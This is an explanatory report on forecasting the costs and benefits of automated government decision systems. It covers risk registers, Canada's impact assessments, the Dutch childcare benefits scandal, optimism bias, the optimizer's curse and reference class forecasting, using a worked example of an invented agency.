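The invented agency's benefit-cost ratio is now about 0.8, and even that assumes nothing goes badly wrong. The agency has not counted the cost of losing in court, years of compensation payments or the harm to people it wrongly accuses. Officials usually include such risks in a forecast through a risk register, a contingency sum or an impact assessment.

### Risk registers and contingency sums

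A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong with a project. For each one, officials write down how likely it is, how much damage it would do, what they are doing about it and who is responsible. Multiplying a risk's probability by its cost gives its expected cost. A contingency sum is money the agency keeps in reserve for risks that do happen.

Many registers use ratings instead of pounds. Officials rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two. Suppose the agency's register contains these two risks.

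| Risk | Probability | Cost | Likelihood × impact | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers late | 60% | £1m | 4 × 2 = 8 | £0.6m |
| A court finds the fraud flags unlawful | 2% | £500m | 1 × 5 = 5 | £10m |

The court ruling has the lower rating, although its expected cost is about 17 times higher. The scale stops at 5, so a £500 million loss counts as only two and a half times as bad as a £1 million one. If the agency treats any score below 6 as "low", it may never estimate what the ruling would cost.

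The £500 million is easy to reach. The system flags 20,000 people a year, or 100,000 in five years. If a court then rules against the flags, and reviewing cases and paying refunds and compensation costs an average of £5,000 per person, the total is £500 million. Adding the expected £10 million to the project's costs lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.7. In the agency's original forecast, it would have lowered the ratio from 1.9 to 1.5.

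### What a 2% chance hides

The agency has a 98% chance of paying nothing and a 2% chance of paying £500 million, so its expected cost is £10 million. A contingency of that size would be either untouched or £490 million short. The expected cost helps an official decide whether the project is worthwhile, but not whether the agency could afford to pay £500 million. An official who forecasts the most likely outcome will be right 98% of the time with a forecast of zero.

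Each agency can accurately report a low risk of such a failure, but the finance ministry should still expect to pay for failures across government. If 100 agencies each run a system with an independent 2% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the expected total cost is £1 billion.

The 2% is also very hard to defend. Even if 50 similar systems had run without a disaster, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 6%, because 50 systems with that risk would have about a one in twenty chance of all avoiding disaster. The expected cost is £30 million at 6% and £2.5 million at 0.5%.

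The agency can do more to reduce the size of the loss than its probability. If it discovers the fault after one year instead of five, it has to compensate 20,000 people and the loss is £100 million. That cuts the expected cost from £10 million to £2 million, even if the probability stays at 2%. Robodebt ran for about four years after government lawyers first raised doubts, which is partly why its settlements were so large.

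### Canada's impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire about a planned system and the people it could affect. Canada has required one since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current version, which has five steps.

1. At the start of the design phase, officials answer 65 questions about risk. They cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data, and the answers can add up to 169 points.
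2. Officials answer 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. These cover matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy and how people can challenge a decision.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, officials take 15% off the risk score. Otherwise they take off nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.
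5. Officials apply the safeguards for that level, repeat the assessment before launch and publish it.

Systems at Level II or above need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level III systems also need approval from the head of the department, and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

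A small difference in the score can therefore change the benefits forecast a lot. Suppose the invented agency's system gets 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. An officer has to make every final decision, so the agency must keep the five-minute checks that cost it £1.5 million a year. With 62 points for mitigation, just over the 80% threshold, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then in Level II, and the agency may drop the checks. One fewer mitigation point would keep the system in Level III and remove the £1.5 million annual saving from the forecast.

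There is also an odd rule that officials must select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the agency can't answer questions that would have added six points, its score falls from 90 to 84, just under 50%, and the system moves to Level II because the agency knows less about it.

An impact level can't go straight into a business case because it has no probability or sum of money attached. The answers about benefits can be just as hard to use. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that prioritises employment insurance cases, officials could list performance targets, but they wrote that the model aimed to reduce a backlog and improve service, without giving a figure.

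Still, the process requires officials to consult their lawyers before they develop or buy a system, which could prevent a failure like Robodebt if they act on the advice.

### The EU's version

The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on public bodies that use high-risk AI, including systems that assess whether someone can receive benefits. Before using such a system, the public body must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The body does not have to calculate a score or an expected cost.

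The duty was due to apply to new systems from August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date for this group of systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission has said it is preparing guidelines with a template for the assessment.

### How reliable are the ratings?

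Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the risk levels officials gave to automated decision systems with what later went wrong. Without one, it is impossible to say whether Canadian systems rated Level III cause more harm than those rated Level II, or how often a risk rated "low" leads to a scandal. During a review of Canada's directive, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to examine whether the directive's existing requirements were effective.

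Canada would be a good place to start such a study because departments publish their assessments. A researcher could group the systems by level and count later court defeats, upheld complaints and withdrawals. But the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) notes that Canada has changed the questions and the scoring over the years. A Level II rating from 2020 may therefore not mean the same as one from 2026. Disasters are also rare, and if each of 200 systems had a 2% risk, the researcher should expect only four.

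The best evidence on how often officials assess risk at all comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), for which the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems. They reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and most of the rest had ended.

| Question | Systems covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone assessed the risks? | 287 in use or under trial | Yes for 132, no for 81, unknown for 74 |
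| Was the system performing as expected? | 120 in use | Unknown for 42 |
| How risky was it under the AI Act? | 287 in use or under trial | Minimal for 155, limited for 60, high for 30, unknown for 42 |

More than half of current systems (54%) had no risk assessment that their owners knew of. Even among systems that organisations rated as high-risk, a third had none. Some organisations replied that their experiments were at too early a stage for one, which is reasonable for a prototype but not for a system in use. One reason that performance was unknown is that organisations had not always set goals in advance, according to the English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024).

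The ratings look unreliable too. Of three organisations with systems for comparing fingerprints, one rated its system as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. They may have used the systems for different purposes, which would justify different ratings. But the auditors pointed out that organisations have an incentive to avoid a high rating, since it brings much stricter requirements. The organisations supplied all these figures themselves, and the auditors did not check them.

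No later count of the same kind seems to exist. In the Tweede Kamer's *Jaarverslag en slotwet Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld 2024* (2025), a set of written answers to the Dutch lower house, the auditors discussed individual systems. The tax authority was using an algorithm to detect a type of VAT fraud, but had no plan to monitor whether it helped and had not decided what would count as good enough. When members of parliament asked whether the risks of another algorithm had materialised, the auditors replied that they had examined how officials controlled those risks, not whether the harm had occurred.

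### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government has spent years compensating parents whom its tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters or forced to repay childcare benefits. Algorithms were central to identifying suspects, according to DutchNews (2024). The authority's risk-scoring model selected applications for staff to check, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

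Officials did much of the damage after that. *Minder beloven, meer doen* (Van Dam, Dortmans and Sibma, 2025) describes officials who stopped payments to whole groups without examining individual cases and rejected claims over small irregularities in the paperwork. The first parents to be offered compensation had come under suspicion when a fraud team investigated a childminding agency. Attributing the whole compensation bill to an algorithm would therefore be wrong. But people flagged by a more accurate model would still have faced the same harsh process, so a forecast of the model's harm had to include what officials would do with its flags.

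No forecast published before the scandal seems to have included a cost like this. It is more surprising that the estimates remained so low after the scandal broke. The last column below shows what it would cost to give each parent €30,000, the flat payment the government introduced in December 2020.

| Date | Parents expected to qualify | Cost at €30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 287 | €9m |
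| 12 March 2020 | About 1,800 | €54m |
| 13 March 2020 | 20,000 | €600m |
| January 2025 | At most 44,000 | €1.3bn |

Part of the increase resulted from a political choice. The estimate of 1,800 covered parents wrongly required to repay at least €10,000, and a day later the government lowered the threshold to €1,500.

The actual bill is far higher than any figure in the table. In spring 2025 the total budget rose by €173 million to €11.65 billion, of which the government had spent €5.5 billion by the end of 2024. By October 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The 2025 budget equals about €265,000 for each of the 44,000 parents the government has recognised as victims. The flat payment is only a small part of that, because the budget also covers further damages, other help for families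 and the cost of running the operation.

Officials also underestimated how much work compensation would take. They set up the compensation office with 190 case handlers and expected it to grow to 500 staff, but Van Dam and colleagues report that it had about 2,100 by January 2025. In April 2020 the responsible minister expected the work to last at least until the end of 2021. According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), the target is now the end of 2027, the government will probably miss it, and each further year costs about €200 million.

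Some of the money probably went to the wrong people. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Sources who had worked closely on the assessments told NRC that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each €30,000 or more. If that is right, there were at most about 24,000 real victims, and the March 2020 estimate of 20,000 was fairly accurate. The bill was still enormous because the remedy was expensive and hard to administer. Anyone forecasting the cost of a failure should therefore estimate the cost of the remedy separately from the harm.

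The state's liability may still be growing. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

### Harm outside the budget

Compensation eventually appears in somebody's accounts, but a lot of harm never does. In a 2025 debate published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, one politician described parents who had been homeless for years, children in care and people who still could not open a business bank account. None of this cost the tax authority anything before the state accepted responsibility.

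The economic case covers society as a whole, so it should include harm to claimants even if they never sue. The invented agency wrongly flags 16,000 people a year. Suppose each spends three hours finding documents, with their time valued at £10 an hour, and one in a hundred suffers a serious loss worth £5,000, such as rent arrears after a payment stops. The lost time comes to £480,000 a year and the serious losses to £800,000. The total, £1.28 million, is slightly more than the £1.2 million the agency expects to recover from fraud.

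Critics of automation can make the opposite mistake by comparing a system's errors with zero. Officers also make bad decisions, and claimants suffer when a backlog delays their money. Suppose officers get 5% of decisions wrong, while the new system, with an officer checking each result, gets 3% wrong. On the 600,000 claims that the system decides each year, errors fall from 30,000 to 18,000. If the average error costs a claimant £100, the new system saves claimants £1.2 million a year.

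Before it buys anything, the agency can measure the officers' error rate by asking experienced staff to decide a random sample of old claims again without seeing the first decision. The average error rate does not show how far a single mistake can spread, and a wrong rule in the software affects everyone it applies to rather than just one officer's cases. Manual decisions can also go wrong on a large scale, as they did when the Dutch officials stopped payments to whole groups.

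| Over five years | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | £37.5m | |
| Fewer wrong decisions | £6m | |
| Building and running the system | | £45m |
| Harm to people wrongly flagged | | £6.4m |
| 2% chance of a £500m failure | | £10m |
| Total | £43.5m | £61.4m |

The ratio is now about 0.7. This calculation treats the £500 million as a measure of real harm and the work of putting it right, since compensation itself only moves money from taxpayers to claimants. If the system got 7% of decisions wrong instead of 3%, the £6 million benefit would become a £6 million cost and the ratio would fall to about 0.6.

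## Why forecasts come out too high

The invented agency's benefit-cost ratio started at 1.9 and fell to about 0.7 after corrections. Real forecasts also tend to be too optimistic. Forecasters may honestly believe estimates that are too high, they may exaggerate on purpose, or the approval process may select proposals whose estimates happen to be too high. The cause matters because warning people about optimism won't stop them from lying, and punishing forecasters achieves little if the bias comes from the approval process and none of them made a mistake.

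### Honest error

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down privately how much longer the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

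The expert's own estimate had been about two years, like everyone else's. He knew how the other teams had done, but hadn't thought to use that knowledge until Kahneman asked.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, used the term planning fallacy for people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take or what it will cost, even when they know that similar tasks have usually overrun. They attributed this to forecasting from the details of the case at hand, which Kahneman later called the inside view. The outside view starts instead from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, applied the idea to organisations, which tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

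The inside view leads to optimism because a plan has many ways to fail, each of them unlikely. Suppose an automation project depends on 20 things, such as clean data, a prompt legal review and a supplier who keeps its best engineers, and each has a 95% chance of going well. A planner who considers them one at a time will expect each to go well, but the chance that all 20 do is only 36%. Adding a safety margin rarely solves the problem, because people start from the plan and adjust too little.

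*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites an experiment in which psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted. It also describes 44 chemical plants that cost more than twice their initial estimates, and whose managers kept underestimating the cost at every later stage. The students are better evidence of honest error because they had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, whereas a manager in a chemical company may understate costs to get a plant approved.

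Honest error is the likely cause when forecasters would give the same figure in private, as Kahneman's team did, or when they would lose money by being wrong. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for it. A business case that has a detailed plan but nothing about how similar projects turned out also suggests honest error.

### Deliberate exaggeration

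Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately overstating benefits or understating costs to win approval. According to TR News, Martin Wachs, an American planning professor, wrote that planners and consultants had often "cooked" public transport forecasts to produce numbers "dramatic enough to gain federal support for the projects".

A forecaster can inflate a forecast by choosing favourable assumptions, without falsifying a calculation. A computer model will predict more passengers if the forecaster assumes that jobs in the city centre will grow quickly or that car ownership will grow slowly. The invented agency could add £3 million a year to its forecast by assuming that its system will decide 80% of claims instead of 60%.

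In a 2002 article subtitled "Error or Lie?", Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl made the best-known case that forecasters lie. Of the 258 transport projects they studied, almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that technical errors would have made some estimates too high and others too low, and that optimistic forecasters would have learned from experience, so they concluded that lying was the best explanation.

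Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote interviews about British transport projects in which people in the industry described the pressure to exaggerate. One said that a planner often knows the budget is too low but finds it hard to tell councillors, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. A project manager said that many consultants have "an incentive to try to prolong the life of projects" because they need to make a profit.

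Ministers, departments and suppliers each have their own reasons to make optimistic forecasts. A minister faces an election every few years, while a large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from planning to opening, so somebody else will have to explain the result. The premier of New South Wales publicised a low budget of A$7 million for the Sydney Opera House and hurried construction so that no successor could stop it. The building cost A$102 million. According to the architect's son, the published budget was an eighth of the real one.

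Departments compete for a limited amount of money, so a department that forecasts honestly may lose to one that doesn't. Suppliers can bid low to win a contract and then charge heavily for changes, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the "winner's blessing". A system that applies benefits law is especially vulnerable to this, because the law is bound to change.

Comparing rail and road forecasts offers a partial test of the idea that competition for money encourages exaggeration. Rail projects typically compete with each other for grants, while highway agencies tend to receive road money in blocks that they can divide up. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of inaccuracy for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. This fits the idea, but road forecasters have also had more practice because road projects are more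 common.

Some evidence also suggests that forecasters do improve. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* describes research by Voulgaris on New Starts, a US federal grant programme for public transport. Between 1990 and 2003, forecasters had a motive to overestimate passenger numbers because they were competing for scarce funds. Yet across 67 completed projects, Voulgaris found that forecasts of passengers and costs became steadily more accurate. The federal government changed the programme's rules over the same period, partly because biased forecasts had damaged its credibility, so better incentives may partly explain the improvement.

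Forecasters can be biased without being corrupt. Brinkman (2003) interviewed 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada for *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*. Those who assumed that their work had little effect on the decision were the most likely to introduce bias. Some Danish ministries seem to have behaved similarly when they added financial benefits to IT projects that they had to carry out in any case.

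The clearest sign of strategic misrepresentation is a private estimate that is less favourable than the published one. Other signs are doubtful assumptions that all favour the project, and figures that improved after the team learned how much benefit it needed to show.

### Selection

A department can end up with inflated forecasts even if every forecaster is honest and competent. Suppose ten teams each propose a project worth £10 million, though nobody knows the true value. Their estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of £5 million, so about two thirds fall between £5 million and £15 million. The department funds the project with the highest estimate.

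Any one team has only a 16% chance of producing an estimate above £15 million, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten teams will. The highest of the ten estimates is on average £17.7 million, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The project then delivers £10 million, which is £7.7 million (43%) less than forecast, even though nobody is at fault.

| Proposals compared | Average of the highest estimate | Average disappointment |
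|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.0m | None |
| 3 | £14.2m | £4.2m |
| 10 | £17.7m | £7.7m |
| 30 | £20.2m | £10.2m |
| 100 | £22.5m | £12.5m |

Forecasts for approved projects tend to be too high because projects with high estimates are more likely to win approval. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this selection effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the chosen project's estimate can be too high on average even when the projects aren't equally good. Write V for a project's estimated value and T for its true value. The chosen project has the highest V, and the best project has the highest T, so T − V for the chosen project can't be greater than T − V for the best one. For the best project, T − V averages zero because its estimate is unbiased. For the chosen project, T − V must therefore average less than zero, unless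 the department is certain to choose the best project, in which case it averages zero.

The disappointment is smaller when some projects are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error for three equally good options. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 if they are two apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a simulation error.

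Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, used this selection effect to challenge Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would be scattered around zero. They replied that this holds for proposals as a whole but not for the approved ones, the only ones whose results anyone sees.

To estimate the size of the effect, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's national plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the truth. They added random, unbiased errors to produce imaginary forecasts, then chose the 100 projects with the best forecast ratios of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and their forecasts overstated benefits by about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%. Average cost overruns in 21 studies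 of real projects ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could account for many of them.

Selection also makes other biases worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that when some proposals are more biased than others, choosing the highest estimate favours the most biased. If one of the ten teams adds £5 million to its estimate, its chance of winning rises from 10% to about 34%.

The selection argument assumes that estimates influence decisions. Some studies have found that benefit-cost ratios have little or no effect on which transport projects governments choose. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost, at least, nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that officials drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. But selection on forecast benefits can't explain much of the over-optimism when a ministry had to replace an obsolete system regardless of the benefits.

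### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's correction, known as shrinkage, moves each estimate towards the average for proposals of its kind:

adjusted estimate = α × V + (1 − α) × M

α = 1 ÷ (1 + σₑ² ÷ σₜ²)

V is the proposal's own estimate and M is the average true value of such proposals. σₑ is the standard deviation of the estimating errors, and σₜ is that of the true values. The weight α, which lies between 0 and 1, is close to 1 when estimates are precise or proposals differ greatly in value, and close to 0 when the differences between estimates are mostly noise.

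In the example all ten projects have the same true value, so σₜ and α are both zero, and the adjusted estimate for each project is £10 million, the correct value. If the true values also had a standard deviation of £5 million, α would be 0.5, and an estimate of £20 million would fall to £15 million. An estimate of £4 million would rise to £7 million, since a very low estimate is probably too low.

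Shrinkage can also change which project ranks first. Suppose M is £10 million, σₜ is £5 million, and a department must choose between a novel AI system and an extension of software it already runs.

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | α | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel AI system | £20m | £10m | 0.2 | £12.0m |
| Extension of existing software | £16m | £2.5m | 0.8 | £14.8m |

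Nobody knows M or σₜ for government automation. If the department assumes that true values vary more than they do, it will shrink its estimates too little. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for Meta, which runs randomised tests of changes to its products and tends to overestimate the effects of the ones it launches. The method uses the company's data to determine how much to shrink each estimate, and it reduced the bias in both simulations and real tests. A ministry that approves a dozen IT projects a year and seldom measures their benefits has far less data to use.

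### Can it be useful to underestimate the difficulties?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a project's difficulties can be useful, because it can lead people to start worthwhile projects they would otherwise avoid. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he described a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that relied on local bamboo. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found new supplies elsewhere and began research into other crops, which left the mill less dependent on a single source. If the planners had foreseen the problem, they might never have built the mill.

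According to Hirschman's idea of the Hiding Hand, people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them, and so they also underestimate the benefits that their solutions will bring. If the two mistakes are about the same size, they cancel out, and people take on worthwhile projects that would have frightened them off had they known the difficulties.

In their 2016 paper *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein replied that the two mistakes seldom cancel out. Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. In Flyvbjerg's much larger collection, benefits made up for a cost overrun only about one time in five. In the other cases, people had not foreseen the difficulties, and their creativity had not made up for them.

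Hirschman's defenders objected to the test. Lavagnon Ika argued in 2018 that it relied on a distorted version of Hirschman's argument, because figures for cost and early benefits are weak evidence of how people solve problems or what a project leads to in the long run. Philipp Lepenies added that a statistical test was the wrong way to understand what Hirschman meant.

They have a point, because the test is stricter than necessary. Suppose a project is forecast to cost £10 million and bring £30 million in benefits. If it ends up costing £20 million and the benefits arrive as forecast, there are no extra benefits to make up for the overrun, but the project was still worth doing. Even so, Hirschman's principle is little use to someone writing a business case. An official can't know beforehand whether a hidden difficulty will inspire a solution, and the money might have done more good in another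 project. When an agency automates decisions, claimants may also suffer while staff look for a solution.

### Can data separate the explanations?

Nobody can directly measure the selection effect by comparing forecasts with results for both approved and rejected proposals, because rejected projects have no results.

Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs data only on completed projects. If selection contributes to the overestimates and the errors simply add to the true value, the overestimate should be larger for projects that turned out worse, because a poor project needs an estimate that happens to be too high to be approved. But promoters of a poor project also have more reason to exaggerate, which would produce the same pattern.

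Budzier and Flyvbjerg tried to separate the explanations for IT by examining how cost overruns were distributed across 1,471 projects.

| Cost compared with forecast | Share of projects | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% under | 6% | Politics |
| From 30% under to 48% over | 77% | Normal performance |
| More than 48% over | 17% | Managers blind to rare disasters |

Each group fitted a different statistical curve, which the researchers took as evidence of a different cause. This is weak evidence about motives. The researchers set the boundaries between groups by hand, as a first approximation. Their "politics" category also includes budget cuts made after approval, which are different from misleading people to get approval. The size of an overrun can't show what the forecaster believed, because a large one could result from honest optimism, a lie or bad luck.

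Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish transport projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average before construction was ready to start, although the increase was 20% or less for half of the projects. After the final decision to go ahead, costs rose by only 4% on average. Most of the underestimation was therefore in the early estimates. The government effectively chose which projects to build on the basis of those estimates, because it hardly ever removed a project from the plan.

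This pattern fits selection, since the early estimates were both the least certain and the most influential. It also fits exaggeration by local politicians and businesses who wanted a project in the plan. It fits less well with lying by the transport agency, because the agency's budget didn't depend on the estimates for particular projects. Some of the increase came from additions to projects already in the plan. Eliasson doubts that anyone can establish how much each cause contributes.

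Government IT might follow the same pattern, since its cost data start only from the final business case. An agency could check by comparing the result with its first estimate as well as the one in the final business case.

A department could learn more about why its forecasts are too high by having a new team estimate the value of some approved and some rejected proposals without seeing the original figures. If selection is the main problem, the new estimates will tend to be lower for the approved proposals and higher for the rejected ones. If the original teams exaggerated throughout, the new estimates will tend to be lower for both. Shared optimism is harder to detect, because the new team may have it too.

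### What to do about each cause

Forecasters can correct honest errors with data from outside the project. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking them by what percentage a new system will exceed its budget, because this question is more likely to make them think about how other projects turned out. When asked what the system will cost, they think about its components instead.

Outside data does less against deliberate exaggeration, because a team that expects reviewers to cut its benefits by 20% can raise them by 25% first. Such a team needs an incentive to be accurate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe British proposals under which a local authority would pay at least 10% of a transport project's cost, at least half of any overrun within a set allowance, and everything beyond that allowance. Similarly, the finance ministry could take an automation project's forecast cashable saving out of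 the agency's budget in advance. The agency would then be more careful about promising £12 million, but if it didn't make the saving, claimants would get a worse service. Harsh penalties can also encourage padding. Eliasson cites Italian authorities that overestimated what their projects would need, possibly because they feared overruns, which may have left contractors room to take advantage.

Forecasters can correct for selection bias by shrinkage, which pulls estimates toward the average, or by having people who had no part in the first estimate make a new one for the winning proposal. If the second estimate is unbiased and independent of the first, it has no selection bias, because nobody used it to choose the winner. Demanding a higher benefit-cost ratio improves the average quality of approved projects but widens the gap between forecast and actual benefits, because the estimates that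 pass are more inflated by chance. Eliasson recommends investigating more projects than the government can afford to build and cancelling the weakest as better figures arrive. This would also reduce the reward for exaggerating early on.

An agency that can't tell why its forecasts are too high should start with the record of finished projects. Their results already reflect whatever optimism, exaggeration and selection went into their approval, so a correction based on them can be right on average even if nobody knows the cause. This correction won't improve the choice between similar projects, because it changes all their estimates by the same proportion. Shrinkage can improve that choice, but an agency that applies both corrections in full will correct for selection twice.

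## Correcting a forecast with the record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting corrects a new project's forecast by using the results of a reference class, a set of finished projects similar enough for their results to be informative. The forecaster estimates how far projects of this kind usually end up from their forecasts, without trying to predict what will go wrong this time.

### From finished projects to an uplift

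*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, building a distribution of their results, and comparing the new project with that distribution. Officials also have to decide how much risk of an overrun they will accept.

1. Choose the class. It should be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable.
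2. Build the distribution. Divide each project's actual cost by its forecast cost and put the ratios in order.
3. Place the new project in the distribution. Treat it as an ordinary member of the class unless there is evidence that its team forecasts better or worse than the others did.
4. Choose the acceptable risk of an overrun.
5. Read off the uplift, which is the percentage to add to the estimate.

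Suppose ten finished projects have cost ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 4.2. An agency that accepts a 20% risk of an overrun uses 1.3, because eight of the ten projects stayed within that ratio, and adds 30% to its estimate. An agency that accepts a 50% risk uses 1.0, which five projects stayed within, and adds nothing.

Ten projects are too few for real use. Flyvbjerg's uplifts for British road projects came from 172 finished ones.

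| Accepted risk of an overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

A road estimated to cost £100 million therefore gets a budget of £115 million if the funder accepts a 50% chance of an overrun, and £132 million if it accepts a 20% chance. The uplift applies to the estimate before any contingency is added, because contingency already covers some of the same risk.

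Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level for a funder with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. A single project with no other source of money needs the 80% or 90% level. The 50% level works for the funder with many projects only if the savings are about as large as the overruns. If each of the ten projects above had an estimate of £10 million, budgets at the 50% level would total £100 million, but the bill would be £140 million because one project cost more than four times its estimate. That funder needs to budget using the mean ratio, 1.4, instead of the median, and in IT the two are far apart.

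### The first uses in British transport

In 2003 the Green Book told officials to adjust for optimism using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to produce the figures, and published them in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). From August 2004, local authorities had to make this adjustment when they applied for transport funding. The figures covered only construction costs. The guidance set no reduction for benefits because there wasn't enough data.

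The first recorded use came two months later, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which was reviewing the business case for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts instead. It calculated that the promoter needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for a final business case and the tram line had not yet reached the outline stage.

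A 2005 draft business case for the tram put the chance of staying within the available funding at more than 95%, when data the planners already had suggested about 80%, according to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018). The tram cost 52% more than planned, after adjusting for inflation. The 57% uplift would just have covered that, if both percentages refer to the same starting estimate. One project isn't enough to validate the method, but here the record of other railways was a better guide to the cost than the team's own risk analysis.

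### Official adjustments for IT and for benefits

According to the current edition of the UK government's Green Book, an organisation should base the size of each adjustment to costs, duration and benefits on its own record of forecast errors, or on that of similar public bodies. The passage on optimism bias gives no percentage for IT or for benefits.

An organisation without such a record can use the generic values in an older document, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. They come from a 2002 study in which Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, examined 50 completed projects of all kinds. For software, which falls under "equipment/development", the adjustment ranges from 10% to 200% for capital costs and from 10% to 54% for duration. Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend any figure for benefits, so HM Treasury told officials without other evidence to check how far benefits could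 fall before the project stopped being worthwhile.

Officials start from the upper figure and lower it as they deal with the causes of overruns. Starting high matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they consider. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. An official who starts at 200% and works down will probably end up with a larger adjustment than one who starts at zero and works up, even with the same evidence.

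In the UK government's framework for digital benefits, the Government Digital Service tells officials to begin by cutting the benefits of digital projects by 54% and raising their costs by 200%. It cites HM Treasury's table as the source, but the 54% in that table is the upper figure for delay, not for lost benefits. The 54% cut to benefits therefore seems to rest on a misreading, and no evidence about benefits supports it.

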